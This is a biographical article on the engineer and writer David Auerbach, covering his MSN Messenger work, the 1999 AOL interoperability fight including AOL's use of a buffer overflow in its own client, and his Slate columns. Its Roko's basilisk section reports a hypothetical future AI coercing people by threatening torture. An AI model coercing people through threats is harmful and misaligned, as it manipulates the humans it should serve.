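# David Auerbach: From Microsoft and Google Engineer to Technology Writer

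## Education and engineering work at Microsoft and Google

David Auerbach is an American technology writer who started out as a software engineer. He earned a computer science degree at Yale and joined Microsoft in 1998, where he worked on its instant messaging program, MSN Messenger. He moved to Google in 2004 and left in 2008. He was technology columnist at the online magazine Slate from 2013 to 2016, according to *David B. Auerbach*, a profile by New America, the think tank that made him a fellow in 2016. He has published two books, the memoir *Bitwise* (2018) and *Meganets* (2023), which is about large data networks that he believes no one controls.

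Most information about Auerbach's ten years as an engineer comes from his own essays, interviews and memoir. A few details of his account can be checked against patents and a published technical document, and one of those details looks mistaken.

### Childhood and Yale

Auerbach grew up in suburban Los Angeles, the son of two psychiatrists. He got an Apple IIe home computer when he was six, and according to a 2023 interview in The Free Press, no other child on his block had their own computer. His first program was a single line that drew a square. He learned in Logo, a teaching language in which short commands steer a pen around the screen, and by age eight he was writing long animations in it. New America's *A Life in Code* (2018), which reprints the publisher's description of his memoir, also mentions ferns. Drawing a fern is a classic exercise in recursion, in which the program draws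 a stem and then calls itself to draw smaller copies of the whole plant along it.

He also played text adventures such as *Zork* and *Trinity*, in which the player types an English sentence and the program tries to act on it. In an interview for his publisher, Penguin Random House, he called these games "the closest thing to literature that computers had back then". He said in the same interview that he kept returning to literature and the humanities as a "counterweight to the rigid data ...".

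Auerbach gives the fullest account of that split himself, in a passage of *Bitwise* that Literary Hub published as *When English and Computer Code Both Feel Like Foreign Languages*. He first spoke English at four and first programmed at six, and he writes that English feels no more native to him than Logo or C. At college he found that each humanities course had its own dialect. He worked out what the professor wanted, fitted one or two ideas into it and threw away ninety per cent of what had interested him. When he had to decide between a programming job and graduate school in philosophy or literature, "the choice was obvious". He kept reading while he programmed, and he pairs Ralph Ellison's novels with learning C, Robert Musil's with writing a compiler, and James Joyce's with his job at Google. Those pairings are rather neat, and memoirists do arrange their pasts, but New America's profile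 also credits him with scholarly research on Joyce and Shakespeare, so his interest in literature was more than a pose for the book.

### The MSN Messenger team

Auerbach graduated in the summer of 1998, moved to Redmond, Washington, and joined the Microsoft group building MSN Messenger, according to *Chat Wars*, his 2014 essay in the magazine n+1. He was the group's youngest member, according to Slashdot's summary of the essay, *David Auerbach Explains the Inside Baseball of MSN Messenger vs. AIM*. Gizmodo, which interviewed him in 2018, reports that he began as an intern at 22 and joined full time in 1999. An internship might explain some of the difference, but his own written account is the better guide.

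A messaging service of this kind has two parts, a client and a server. The client is the program on the user's computer, with the contact list and the window for typing. The server is the company's machine that the client connects to. The protocol specifies what messages the two exchange, in what form and in what order.

*MSN Messenger Service 1.0 Protocol* (Movva and Lai, 1999) describes how Microsoft's protocol connects two users. When one user wants to chat with another, her client sends a message to a "notification server", which refers her client to a second machine, the "switchboard server". Once she has connected, the other user's notification server directs his client to the same switchboard. The conversation runs through the switchboard, so the two computers never need a direct connection.

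Auerbach worked on the Messenger client. According to a passage of *Chat Wars* reproduced in istartedsomething's *MSN Messenger and AIM instant messenger war* (2014), his group had finished "the user part of the program" and was waiting for the server team to connect the service to Hotmail, Microsoft's e-mail service. After the group had fixed every bug it could find, Auerbach added a feature "just for fun" that let Messenger users reach people on AOL's rival program. This set off the 1999 contest between Microsoft and AOL.

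Microsoft also filed a patent on the idea behind that feature on 21 July 1999, with Auerbach and a colleague, Benjamin Mejia, as the inventors. In *System and method for multi-protocol communication in a computer network*, Auerbach and Mejia (2003) begin by comparing instant messaging with the telephone and e-mail. A caller need not care which company serves the person at the other end, because all telephone companies share a standard protocol, and e-mail works the same way. Instant messaging had no such standard, so a user who wanted to reach friends on two services had to join and log on to both.

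Their remedy was a translation layer inside the client. The user types into one window, and the program holds the message in a common format. A routing module passes it to the module for the recipient's service, which rewrites it in that service's protocol. Incoming messages go through the same steps in reverse. The client can also query each service for its capabilities, to avoid sending unsupported commands, and merge contact lists from several services into one.

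### The "somebody is typing" notice

In 2014 Auerbach wrote a Slate article headlined "I Built That 'So-and-So Is Typing' Feature in Chat", adding that he was not sorry. The Ringer's *Typing Awareness Indicators and a Certain Kind of Chat App Hell* (2016) quotes his reason for building it. When a chat partner stopped replying, the user could not tell whether the partner was writing a long message or waiting for an answer. Microsoft could not make its users polite, but it could show them what was going on. He also gave Gizmodo a more practical reason. A dropped dial-up connection took a while to register, so someone who appeared to be online might already have gone. A typing notice showed that the person was still connected.

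Glasser and Liffick (2003) describe the mechanism in *System and method for activity monitoring and reporting in a computer network*, a patent that Microsoft also filed on 21 July 1999. The sender's client runs a timer. If the user has typed anything during the interval, the client sends a short activity message and restarts the timer. When that message arrives, the recipient's client displays the notice and starts its own timer. If that timer runs out before another activity message arrives, the notice disappears, so the sender's client never has to send a message saying that typing has stopped.

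Auerbach's recollection roughly matches this. He told Gizmodo that the first keystroke triggered the notice, further typing repeated it, and it disappeared after five or ten seconds without a keystroke. The design was wasteful. The team estimated that typing notices made up 95 per cent of the messages passing through the servers.

In *Digital force field* (2023), Auerbach told the New Zealand Listener, "My name is on the patent," and added that he had done the work with other people. But the front page of the 1999 filing lists only Daniel Glasser and Stephen Liffick as inventors, as does a later patent with the same title, Glasser and Liffick (2008). The most likely explanation is that he misremembered. He is named on a different Messenger patent, about multiple protocols, which Microsoft filed on the same day through the same law firm. Five years before the Listener interview, he had told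 Gizmodo only that he was sure "some patent" existed.

He may still have built the feature, since American patent law credits the people who conceived an invention, and someone else may well write the code. Gizmodo's wording, that he "helped build" the typing notice, fits the evidence better than the Slate headline.

The idea was not new with Microsoft either. When the company received another patent under the same title in October 2003, a reader complained in Techdirt's *Microsoft Patents "Michelle Is Typing A Message…"* (2003) that messaging programs had offered such notices for at least thirty years. Techdirt's writer was not sure about the thirty years but thought the idea obvious, and remembered seeing it first in Yahoo's program. IBM also has a claim to the idea. Hertz Foundation's *Inventing the rolling dots indicator, 20 years before text messaging* describes how Sandeep Singhal and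 his colleagues at IBM first tried showing a reply letter by letter as it was typed. People hated being watched and began drafting their replies elsewhere, so the team changed the display to show only that someone was typing. The foundation dates this only to about twenty years before its article, which is too vague to settle who came first. A 1997 patent application, *Method and system for efficient network desirable chat feedback*, does predate Auerbach's arrival at Microsoft, and it shows that engineers were already working on feedback between chat partners.

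Users disagree about the result. The Ringer's writer found the dots tormenting and wanted them off by default, while Naomi Baron, a linguist she interviewed, found them soothing while waiting for her son to answer. Auerbach has no particular regrets, but he told Gizmodo that every service should let people turn the notice off.

### The smiley face

The Free Press opens its profile of Auerbach with the incorrect claim that he invented the smiley face emoticon at Microsoft. An emoticon, in the original sense, is a face made of typed characters. London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* traces :-) and :-( to September 1982, when a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University proposed them on a message board to distinguish jokes from serious remarks. Auerbach was a small child at the time. The round smiling face is older, drawn by the graphic designer Harvey Ball for an insurance company in 1963.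 Some accounts instead say that Auerbach introduced smileys to America, which is also wrong because the 1982 proposal came from Carnegie Mellon, in Pittsburgh.

The Listener reports that in 1999 Auerbach introduced graphic emoticons to Messenger, so that smiley faces appeared as small pictures in the conversation. He seems to regard this as his own work, because he contrasts it with the typing notice, which he shared with others. The credit rests on his word, but the claim is modest and nothing contradicts it. It does not establish whether another chat program had picture smileys first.

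### Microsoft's rise and decline, as he saw it

*Chat Wars* also contains a theory of the company, which High Scalability's *This is why Microsoft won. And why they lost* quotes at length. Auerbach argues that Microsoft's strength lay in taking over other people's ideas, improving them and tying them together. When it entered a market, it made a product just enough better than the best existing one, then stopped improving it. The quality of a Microsoft product therefore depended on the quality of its rivals. Lotus 1-2-3 was a good spreadsheet, so Excel had to be excellent. Word faced weaker competition from WordPerfect and WordStar, and came out "considerably less stellar". Outlook had no dominant e-mail program to beat, and it stayed slow and full of bugs into the early 2000s.

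A visit to the Digital Equipment Corporation, an older computer maker in Massachusetts, convinced Auerbach that he understood "why Microsoft won." He met people there who had worked for twenty years on threading, the way an operating system handles several sequences of instructions at once. Half the staff had doctorates, and nobody cut corners to ship sooner.

Auerbach describes the decline at Microsoft as a growth of bureaucracy. When the Messenger project began, a programmer with a good idea took it to his boss, tried it, and added it if it worked. Later he had to clear it with "a hundred people", and someone along the way would drop it. Under the company's "stack rank" system, managers rated employees against one another rather than against a fixed standard, so a colleague's success could lower an employee's own rating. Auerbach thinks the system also set teams against each other. Managers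 wanted more staff, too, and lobbied to take over independent groups. His main example is NetDocs, a planned suite for editing documents over the internet, which absorbed several small groups in the late 1990s. The Office division then absorbed NetDocs and cancelled it, leaving Google free to release Google Docs in the mid-2000s.

This is one junior engineer's view, written about a decade after he left. He saw the Messenger group from the inside, but Excel, Outlook and the fight over NetDocs involved other divisions. The theory of quality is attractive but rests on three products, and one of them fits poorly. WordPerfect was the leading word processor at the end of the 1980s, so calling it weak opposition comes close to judging it by what Microsoft later did to it. The NetDocs story also assumes that the product would have been good enough to keep Google out. He is more reliable on the change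 in daily work, from asking one boss to asking a hundred people, because he experienced it himself. He also describes the decline as still going on in 2014, but Microsoft's later growth has not supported that judgment.

### Google

The Free Press dates his move to Google to 2004 and says the company was hiring many Microsoft engineers at the time. No other profile gives a starting year, but the date is consistent with The Daily Beast's contributor note, which says he spent ten years at the two companies combined. That matches the span from 1998 to his departure in 2008.

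Far less is on record about Auerbach's job at Google than about his work on Messenger. He told Penguin Random House that he worked on infrastructure for the search engine, and the publisher's description of his memoir mentions the servers behind Google's stores of data. He summed up his engineering career for the Listener as "really arcane backend server stuff," which fits Google much better than the Messenger client. Trea's *David Benjamin Auerbach*, a patent listing, includes several Google patents under that name, one of them on selectively storing event data. The inventor lived in Brooklyn, and the middle initial matches, but nothing confirms that he is the same man.

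Auerbach has drawn two different lessons from the job. In the interview for *Bitwise*, he remembered the search engine of the 2000s as fairly free of the categories he dislikes in social media. People typed whatever phrase they wanted and got back a ranked list, without having to choose from a menu or set of hashtags. In 2023 he told The Free Press that Google had given him "a close-up look at AI" and at how hard such systems were to control. When something went wrong, he said, AI made the cause harder to find and the fault harder to fix without breaking something else. The two accounts are compatible, but he gave the second while promoting a book about systems that escape their owners' control, and he has not described a particular incident to support it.

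Auerbach was not an early employee of Microsoft, although the Kirkus review of *Bitwise* calls him "an early employee at both Microsoft and Google". Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in 1975, twenty-three years before he arrived, and he says he worked there "during its middle-age". Google was younger, about six years old in 2004, but it went public that year, and he places his time there in its period of "massive growth". On his website he writes only that he "previously worked for Google and Microsoft". He did join MSN Messenger early, about a year before it had any users.

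## The 1999 contest between MSN Messenger and AOL

A messaging program is useful only if people can reach their friends on it. In the summer of 1999, AOL had the largest group of users, on AIM, and Microsoft was about to release a rival with none. Auerbach's extra feature, which the team called "interop", let Messenger log in to Microsoft's and AOL's servers at the same time and show friends from both in one list. He explains this in the passage that istartedsomething reproduces.

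Estimates of AIM's size vary widely. Auerbach remembers a hundred million users, and The Christian Science Monitor's *High-stakes instant-message battle*, from August 1999, cites estimates of about 80 million a day. Microsoft (1999) said in November that its 4.5 million active users equalled 30 per cent of AIM's, which implies that AIM had about 15 million. Microsoft had a motive to understate the gap, but the larger numbers probably include many people who had signed up and then stopped using AIM.

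AOL had a financial reason to keep other programs out. In Digital Trends' *Simplicity breeds success*, Eric Bosco, an AIM engineer who rose to vice president, explains that people who connected through other software used AOL's servers, which cost money to run, but didn't see the advertisements shown in AOL's own software.

Auerbach began the feature as a diversion. He and his program manager expected management to find it too dubious to ship, but management liked it. Microsoft (1999) announced Messenger on 21 July, a few hours before people could download it, and advertised the link to AIM as the first of its kind.

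### Copying AIM's protocol

A Messenger user who wanted to reach AIM friends typed in an AIM screen name and password. Messenger sent them directly to AOL's server and then had to communicate with it using AIM's protocol, OSCAR. AOL kept OSCAR private, so Auerbach had to reverse engineer it by observing it in use. He opened an AIM account and ran AOL's client alongside a network monitor, a tool that records everything a computer sends and receives. MSPoweruser's *Former Microsoft Developer Reveals How Microsoft Competed With AOL Instant Messaging* quotes his description of the method.

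A recording of this kind is a long sequence of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. In *AOL Buffer Overflow???*, Graham (1999) described the pattern he found in AIM's login messages. Every message began with the same byte, followed by one byte for the general type, two for a sequence number, two for the length, four for the kind of request or reply, and then the content. Someone who compares enough recordings can see which bytes never change, which count upward and which depend on what the user typed. Auerbach's client kept the fixed parts and inserted its own user's text.

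He calls the job inelegant but not very complicated, which seems fair. Robert Graham, who worked in network security, learned the format from the source code of GAIM, an unofficial AIM client for Linux, so other programmers had also decoded much of the protocol. Graham also wrote that AOL had recently taken its documentation off the internet, so some description may once have been public.

### Block and repair

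AOL responded the morning after the release by changing its systems, according to a news report excerpted by Webster (1999) in *CNET News.com*. On 23 July it sent Microsoft a letter, which AOL later described as an offer to "make peace". Microsoft, in a statement of 6 August, described it as notice of a block and a proposed "business arrangement". On 29 July eight companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo and AT&T, sent AOL's chief executive, Steve Case, an open letter asking him to join work on a common standard. Microsoft's *Computer Industry Representatives Call on AOL to Join in Advancing Instant Messaging* (1999) prints the open letter, in which the companies already complain of an "unproductive game of cat and mouse".

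AOL could block Messenger only if its server could distinguish Messenger from AIM. AOL's engineers had written AIM, so they knew how it would respond to messages that the server rarely sent. They would change the server to require one of these responses and refuse the connection when Messenger did not give it. Auerbach would then read the recorded traffic, find what AIM was doing that Messenger was not, fix Messenger and try to release an update the same day. Bosco recalls that his team at AOL kept looking for something in Messenger's behavior that was "not quite AIM-like".

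The contest took more work for Microsoft than for AOL, because Microsoft had to get a new version of Messenger onto every user's computer, while AOL only had to change its own servers.

One of AOL's changes gave an error message to every Messenger user except those who logged in from Microsoft's headquarters. The program worked perfectly for the team in Redmond, and it took them an hour or two to realize what AOL had done.

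Graham wrote on 16 August that AOL had made thirteen changes to its server code "in the past few weeks". He gives no source for the count, but it fits Bosco's memory of 21 rounds in five or six weeks. Both figures come to roughly one change every two days, so Auerbach's recollection that there was something new every day is slightly exaggerated, though it may well have felt that way to those responding to the changes.

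One morning Auerbach found a line of plain English, "HI. -MARK.", in a message from AOL's server. *Chat Wars* describes it as a greeting from one engineer to another while their companies argued in public, and Auerbach writes that he felt some solidarity with the man. No document from 1999 mentions the greeting or the trick with Microsoft's headquarters. Microsoft's statements from that summer quote marketing executives and do not identify who was repairing the client. Auerbach's account, written fifteen years later, is the only source for these details, though his patent on multi-protocol messaging is evidence that he worked in this area.

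AOL publicly accused Microsoft of entering its network without authorization, putting users' privacy at risk and draining its resources. Yusuf Mehdi, a marketing director at Microsoft, replied in the August statement that people were logging in to their own AIM accounts, that their passwords went only to AOL, and that they put no extra load on the servers. The first two points are reasonable. The third holds for people who would otherwise have been using AIM, but Microsoft also hoped to attract people who had never used it, and their messages to AIM users would have added traffic to AOL's servers.

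### The buffer overflow

By 11 August AOL had a different kind of test. Auerbach noticed that its server was sending a long message that looked like nonsense. Messenger ignored it, but AIM sent back a shorter piece of the same nonsense. After half a day he showed it to Jonathan, a fellow engineer who worked on servers, who looked for a few minutes and told him, "This is code", according to *Chat Wars*. Jonathan had noticed several repeats in a row of the byte 90, which is an instruction to do nothing in the machine language of Intel-type processors.

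AOL was exploiting a buffer overflow in its own client. A buffer is memory that a program sets aside for incoming data. If the programmer forgets to check the length of the data, a long message runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites the memory next to it. This usually crashes the program, but someone who knows exactly what lies next to the buffer can choose the extra bytes to make the program do something its author never intended.

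The best account of what AOL did comes from Chappell (1999), a programmer who reverse-engineered the AIM client. *America Online Exploits Bug In Own Software* reports that AIM set aside 256 bytes for one kind of message. These messages were normally short, and an ordinary one that Graham recorded carried 18 characters, the address of AOL's home page. AOL's special message carried 280 bytes, and AIM copied all of them into the 256-byte space.

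What mattered was where the 24 surplus bytes went. When one part of a program hands work to another, the computer notes the place to which it must return afterwards, and it keeps that note close to the buffer. The surplus overwrote the note. Chappell, in *Exploitation Details*, follows the consequences step by step:

1. The routine that had copied the data finished and went back to the place in the note, which was now a place of AOL's choosing.
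2. From there the computer began to run the first part of AOL's message as if it were a piece of the AIM program.
3. These instructions copied four bytes from a fixed spot in AIM's own code into a short reply.
4. They had AIM's normal sending routine send the reply to AOL's server.
5. They repaired the damage, and AIM carried on. The user saw nothing.

The four bytes identified the client to the server as genuine AIM software. If the server received no reply, it disconnected the user. Messenger did not have the bug, and the version that Chappell inspected skipped this kind of message.

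AOL did not need to write a response to this test into any version of AIM, because the bug was already there. Chappell found it in four versions dated between January and August 1999, so copies that people had installed months earlier could pass without an update. The server only had to adjust a few numbers in the message to suit the version. Microsoft, by contrast, had to work out the right answer, build it into Messenger and get its users to upgrade.

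Chappell never observed the test on his own computer, because AOL's server did not send the message to the newer version he was running. But Graham and another investigator, Andrew Schulman, recorded it independently. Both had version 2.0.912, and the message fits that version exactly. AOL may have been testing only some of its users.

These documents closely support Auerbach's account. The message contains the four consecutive 90s and the long stretch of padding zeros that he remembered, and the reply does repeat part of the message. His one technical error is writing that the surplus data overwrote the client's program code, when it actually overwrote the address the program would return to. Either way, AOL's server gained control of the client.

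Microsoft at first worked around AOL's use of the buffer overflow. *Update on the AOL buffer overflow exploit* (Smith, 1999) reported on 23 August that Microsoft had needed only a few days. A new version of Messenger recognized the special message and sent the expected reply without any overflow. Later writers have usually treated AOL's move as one that Microsoft could not answer. Engadget's *Here's how Microsoft tried to win the early instant messaging wars* (2014) describes a flaw that Microsoft could not work around and that AOL "introduced" in August, though the flaw was at least seven months old by then.

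Richard Smith pointed out that AOL could send different code whenever it liked and so produce a different reply. It could, for example, ask for four bytes from somewhere else in AIM's program. Messenger could keep up only by copying each new answer after the fact, by carrying the relevant parts of AOL's program, or by running whatever code AOL sent.

The test made AIM's users less secure, because a program that runs code from a server without asking or telling anyone gives that server the use of the whole computer. Chappell's analysis indicates that AOL took only the four bytes, and there is no evidence that it did anything worse. But Smith warned that overflows are hard to get right, and that one mistake in the code could crash large numbers of customers' machines. AOL also had a reason not to fix the bug, because a repaired client would have failed the test. Chappell checked the new version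 of AIM that AOL released on 24 August and found the bug still there.

### The "Phil Bucking" e-mail

Smith had learned of all this from a stranger. On 11 August 1999 he received an e-mail from a "Phil Bucking", founder of "Bucking Consulting", who claimed to be developing a new messaging program and to have followed the dispute out of professional interest. Chappell reprints the e-mail in *The Phil Bucking Correspondence*. The writer accused AOL of exploiting its own bug and argued that this endangered AOL's customers more than Microsoft's. He suggested that Smith, as a security expert respected by journalists, might help expose it. When Smith replied, the writer sent him a recording of the message and a translation of its machine code the same afternoon.

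He had used a Yahoo account, and Yahoo added the sender's network address to every message. Smith traced the address to a machine at Microsoft.

Microsoft was slow to admit its connection to the e-mail. On the Thursday of that week, according to a *San Jose Mercury* report excerpted by Linux Today, it acknowledged that one of its programmers had apparently posed as an independent consultant, but could not say which one. A day later Rob Bennett, a Microsoft marketing director, said that the e-mail's origin was unclear, and that if it did come from Microsoft, it was the act of an individual. AOL's spokeswoman, Tricia Primrose, called the affair "a fake story about a fake e-mail about a fake issue". Chappell quotes both in *The Allegations* and thinks the affair reflects well on neither. By 23 August, Smith could cite a press report that Microsoft had accepted "Phil" was an employee.

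The e-mail's accusation was true, although the sender used a false identity and the e-mail did not prove the claim. "Bucking" reported that AIM behaved differently when he altered the message, and he took this as a sign that AIM was running the message's contents. Chappell objects that any program behaves differently when its input changes. He proved the accusation by studying the client himself.

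Auerbach does not say who wrote the e-mail, only that "someone" decided to tell the press. He gives a motive that the e-mail left out: if the public learned of the overflow, AOL would have to repair its client and would then lose its test. The new version of AIM later that month showed that the plan had not forced a repair. AOL kept denying that anything was wrong, and newspapers had the forgery to report on.

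### Microsoft withdraws

Engadget's retelling suggests that the contest was over in August, while Bosco's figure of five or six weeks would put its end around the start of September. But on 26 August The Christian Science Monitor still expected it to continue for weeks. By then Microsoft was also trying another approach. It had announced on 18 August that it would publish Messenger's own protocol, which made it easier to ask why AOL kept AIM's private. The technical document by Movva and Lai is the result of that announcement.

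Microsoft gave up the feature on 17 November 1999, when it released a test version of Messenger 2.0 that no longer connected to AIM. Internet News' *Microsoft Concedes to AOL in Messaging War* (1999) reported the next day that Microsoft had done so "after months of battling". The daily rounds may well have died down earlier, which would reconcile Bosco's memory with the announcement, but Microsoft told its users in November that it would stop providing updates to restore the link.

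Mehdi gave security as the reason, saying that to keep the link working, Microsoft would have had to expose Messenger's users to the same kind of risk that AOL had imposed on its own. This is true if the only lasting solution was to let AOL's server run code inside Messenger. But Microsoft had managed without that in August, and Mehdi admitted in the same interview that keeping up had become "more and more challenging", so the strain of keeping up probably mattered as much as concern for security.

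He insisted that AOL had not won. Microsoft counted 1.3 million Messenger users in the United States in mid-August and more than 4.5 million worldwide by November. In an interview published by Microsoft, Mehdi was asked how many of them had used the link to AIM, but he gave only the total number of users.

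## Essays, the Slate column and the 2017 dispute

Auerbach published very little about technology in his first years after Google. The earliest dated piece in *Publications*, the list on his website, is a short story from October 2008, the year he left the company. He then published essays on the science fiction writer Thomas Disch in 2010 and on the philosophers Denis Diderot and Hans Blumenberg in 2011. He also wrote about Russian and Hungarian novelists for The Quarterly Conversation, a literary review, and kept a blog called Waggish, which covered "literature, tech, film, etc."

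Auerbach turned to writing about computers in early 2012 with two long essays, which he announced together on Waggish in *New Articles on Computers and Culture*. Within eighteen months he was writing for Slate.

### The long essays

The online magazine Triple Canopy published the first essay, *Anonymity as Culture*, in February 2012. It describes the people who use 4chan and similar sites. 4chan is a group of message boards where anyone can post without registering, and at the time it drew more than ten million visitors a month. Auerbach calls the users' shared customs "A-culture" and defines it by the deliberate separation of people's real lives from the characters they play online.

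Auerbach is more interested in how anonymity changes people's conversations than in why they want it. On these boards people write rather than speak, almost nobody uses a real name, and posts vanish within minutes or hours. He thinks no earlier social space had all three features. Because posts vanish, a joke survives only if other people repost it. Users can't build a reputation, as people do on Twitter by collecting followers, so they identify with the group instead. A high school dropout and a Harvard doctoral student can argue there without either knowing who the other is.

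The essay then explains three habits of these boards. Constant obscenity drives away anyone who would object to it. Any personal story may be a hoax, so readers trust nothing, and one checks the times of posts that seem to come from two people to see whether one person could have written both. After a while, users start to watch real events as if they were theater. Auerbach draws on the historian Johan Huizinga to argue that all this is play with rules and looks like anarchy only from outside. He adds that dangerous kinds of play can spread before the group reins them in.

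Auerbach's least convincing claim is that constant abuse "inoculates" a board against sincere hatred, because truly hateful views no longer stand out. But if nobody can tell a committed racist from someone joking, the racist can carry on undisturbed. Auerbach partly concedes this when he writes that there is no way to know what the participants really believe.

The second essay, "The Stupidity of Computers", appeared in n+1, which had put about a third of it online by early March 2012. One of its first examples is Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Kosher" to the clue "What grasshoppers eat". Stanley (2012), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Will We Mold Ourselves To Match Our Data?*, sets out the rest of the argument. English is so ambiguous that a program would need to understand the world to understand a sentence.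 Google succeeded where earlier search engines had failed because it ignored meaning and analyzed the links between pages. Computers do handle an "ontology" well, meaning a fixed scheme of categories and relations, such as the boxes for employer, school and relationship status on a Facebook profile. Auerbach writes that computers' "dumbness will become ours", because they can't learn to deal with people as they are, so people will describe themselves in categories that computers can use and eventually think of themselves that way too.

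Jay Stanley admired the essay but pointed out that bureaucracies were sorting people into fixed categories long before computers existed. He also expected computers to "come to us" more than Auerbach allowed, through statistical methods that don't depend on such categories. Tom Lord was much harsher in a comment on *I’m with stupid*, a post on Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type. He accused Auerbach of treating the meaning of a sentence as a mysterious object that a program has to find, and he saw no sense in the warning that people might mistake categories for reality. Lord argued that if Amazon classifies someone as a buyer of talcum powder, that really is how Amazon classifies him.

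Stanley's second reservation has held up best. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text rather than from hand-built categories, and they now hold long conversations in ordinary English. This refutes the essay's premise and weakens its explanation of why people must adapt. Auerbach's observation about forms and profiles still holds, because they still make people choose from a list. A reader of Waggish asked him whether a programmer who accepted the essay's argument should give up programming. He replied that nobody could reverse the spread of classification, but that programmers had a responsibility to make it obvious that the categories were contingent.

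"Chat Wars", his 2014 essay for n+1, recounts his own work in Microsoft's contest with AOL and argues that bureaucracy had ruined Microsoft. Engadget covered the essay that April, although AOL owned Engadget at the time.

### The Bitwise column

Auerbach's first pieces for Slate, in the summer of 2013, drew on his old job. In June he wrote that he would have hired Edward Snowden, the contractor who had just leaked documents from the National Security Agency. In July he used the television series *The Wire* to explain Microsoft's decline, and in August he advised *The Washington Post* on how to become more like Amazon. *Publications* describes the column that followed, Bitwise, as weekly from 2013 to 2016.

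Some of his Slate articles drew on his own experience, such as the one about the typing notice in Messenger. He also wrote about *Robot Odyssey*, a 1980s game in which the player wires up circuits inside robots, and called it the hardest computer game of all time. He had never worked on HealthCare.gov, so for his columns about it he had to work out what was wrong with the site from the outside, much as he had once worked out AOL's protocol.

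HealthCare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, opened on 1 October 2013, and most people who tried to sign up could not. In Slate's *Err Engine Down* (2013), Auerbach ranked it "somewhere in the middle" of all the terrible websites he had seen. The title comes from an error message. *Slate.com dives into the details on Healthcare.gov issues* (2013), a blog post, quotes his explanation that an Oracle database was reporting that its "engine" server was down. The pages loaded, but the part that created accounts was not running. He was probably wrong about the database, since messages in that form come from Oracle's software for checking users' identities, but this does not affect his main point that the fault lay behind the visible pages.

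He then turned to two of the site's contractors. Development Seed had made the front end, the pages that visitors see, and CGI Federal had worked on the back end, the servers that process what visitors enter. In a passage quoted by The Dish's *What's Ailing Healthcare.gov?* (2013), Auerbach argues that coordination between the two "appears to have been nonexistent". His evidence was an interview Development Seed had given months earlier, in which it was enthusiastic about government agencies sharing their code. He thought the firm would never have given the interview had it known the state of the back end. The inference is clever, but the evidence for it is thin. By mid-October he had complicated the picture himself, writing that many more companies were involved and that the government would say very little about who was responsible.

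Later that month a House committee questioned the contractors. In his column on the hearing, Auerbach criticized two of the witnesses, Cheryl Campbell and Andrew Slavitt. He argued that each contractor needed to know in broad terms what the others were building and was responsible for finding out. He wrote that the two witnesses could not explain which parts of the system were failing because they would not accept this responsibility. He added that they did not seem to know the difference between tolerable and intolerable bugs in a new website.

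Another column dealt with testing. Balkinization (2013), a law blog, quotes his figure that only 30 per cent of users had completed an application, and some of those contained errors, such as children listed as spouses. Auerbach asked why the government did not take the site down until it worked. The contractors had done little testing and had not set up testing frameworks, which let programmers rerun the same checks after every change. Without these frameworks, a programmer who fixes one fault can easily cause another and not notice.

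Other writers welcomed the columns. Farrell (2013), in *Neo-Liberalism as Feudalism*, called Auerbach "particularly excellent" on the subject and used his account of the contractors to discuss Colin Crouch's book on capitalism. Scientific American's *HealthCare.gov’s Failure to Launch* agreed that the contractors had sent neither technical staff nor project managers to testify. These writers valued his ability to explain the failure, but were no better placed than he was to check the details.

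The columns also brought Slate a National Magazine Award nomination. *National Magazine Awards 2014 Finalists Announced*, from the American Society of Magazine Editors (ASME), lists the magazine as a finalist for columns and commentary, and New America says the nomination was for Auerbach's coverage of the HealthCare.gov hearings. According to ASME's *Bon Appétit, National Geographic, New York and The New Yorker Top Winners*, the award went to The New Yorker for three columns by its television critic, Emily Nussbaum.

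### Roko's basilisk

In July 2014 Auerbach wrote about LessWrong, a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, and an argument that had caused trouble there four years earlier. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, a user called Roko argued that a very powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture anyone who had imagined it but not helped build it, because the fear of torture might make people help. Only those who had heard the argument would be in danger, so it was named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. Other users objected that once the AI existed, it would have no real reason to carry out the threat.

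Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. Auerbach took this as a sign of how seriously the community treated the idea. He described LessWrong users as "freaked out" by it, and reported Yudkowsky's account that it had given several of them nightmares and brought them close to breakdown. He also passed on the suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

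A LessWrong contributor responded to the article the following year, objecting mainly that Auerbach never addressed how many users, if any, believed the argument, even though commenters had rejected it at once. The contributor also thought Auerbach's informal tone could make readers think that experts dismiss the underlying question of how a rational agent should decide, although philosophers and computer scientists still work on it. Yudkowsky explained the ban by writing that he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea harmful to anyone who read it would post it in public, and that he had never meant to endorse Roko's conclusion.

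The complaint about numbers is a good one, because a few frightened people are not evidence that a whole community accepted the argument. The remark about autism insults LessWrong's users without explaining anything. But Auerbach had some excuse for misreading them. As the contributor admitted, the ban had kept LessWrong's users from explaining what they thought, and outsiders had to rely on rumor and scraps of old discussions.

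His version was still circulating in July 2026, when *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, a blog post, quoted the Slate article's sentence about nightmares in an attack on people who fear superintelligent AI.

### Facilitated communication

Auerbach's longest investigation for Slate appeared in its medical section rather than in Bitwise. *Facilitated Communication Is a Cult That Won’t Die* (2015) attacks a method in which people with severe disabilities who can't speak type while a facilitator supports their hand or arm. Auerbach argues that the facilitator produces the words, usually without realizing it. Psychologists call this the ideomotor effect, which also explains how a Ouija board seems to spell out messages.

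A simple test can settle who is writing. The experimenter shows the disabled person a word that the facilitator can't see, then asks the person to type it. Douglas Biklen, who brought the method to the United States in 1990, referred Auerbach to a 1996 study of this kind as evidence for the method. James Todd, a psychologist and longtime critic, pointed out that the answers were wrong 90 per cent of the time. Biklen replied that the test might be fragile rather than the method, and supporters often say that testing upsets the people who use it. Auerbach asks why, in that case, users who supposedly write papers and speak at conferences within a year or two of starting can't pass on a single word. This is the best argument in the article, and Biklen's reply doesn't answer it.

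The harm can be serious. Police once jailed a father for 80 days after his daughter, through a facilitator, appeared to accuse him of rape. The case collapsed when it turned out that she could repeat the accusation only if the facilitator had heard the question.

Auerbach also wrote about a professor who had been convicted a month earlier for having sexual relations with a disabled man. The professor believed the man had consented by typing. Auerbach approved of the judge's decision to exclude expert testimony about the typing method. An appeals court disagreed with that decision in 2017 and overturned the conviction, and the professor later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge.

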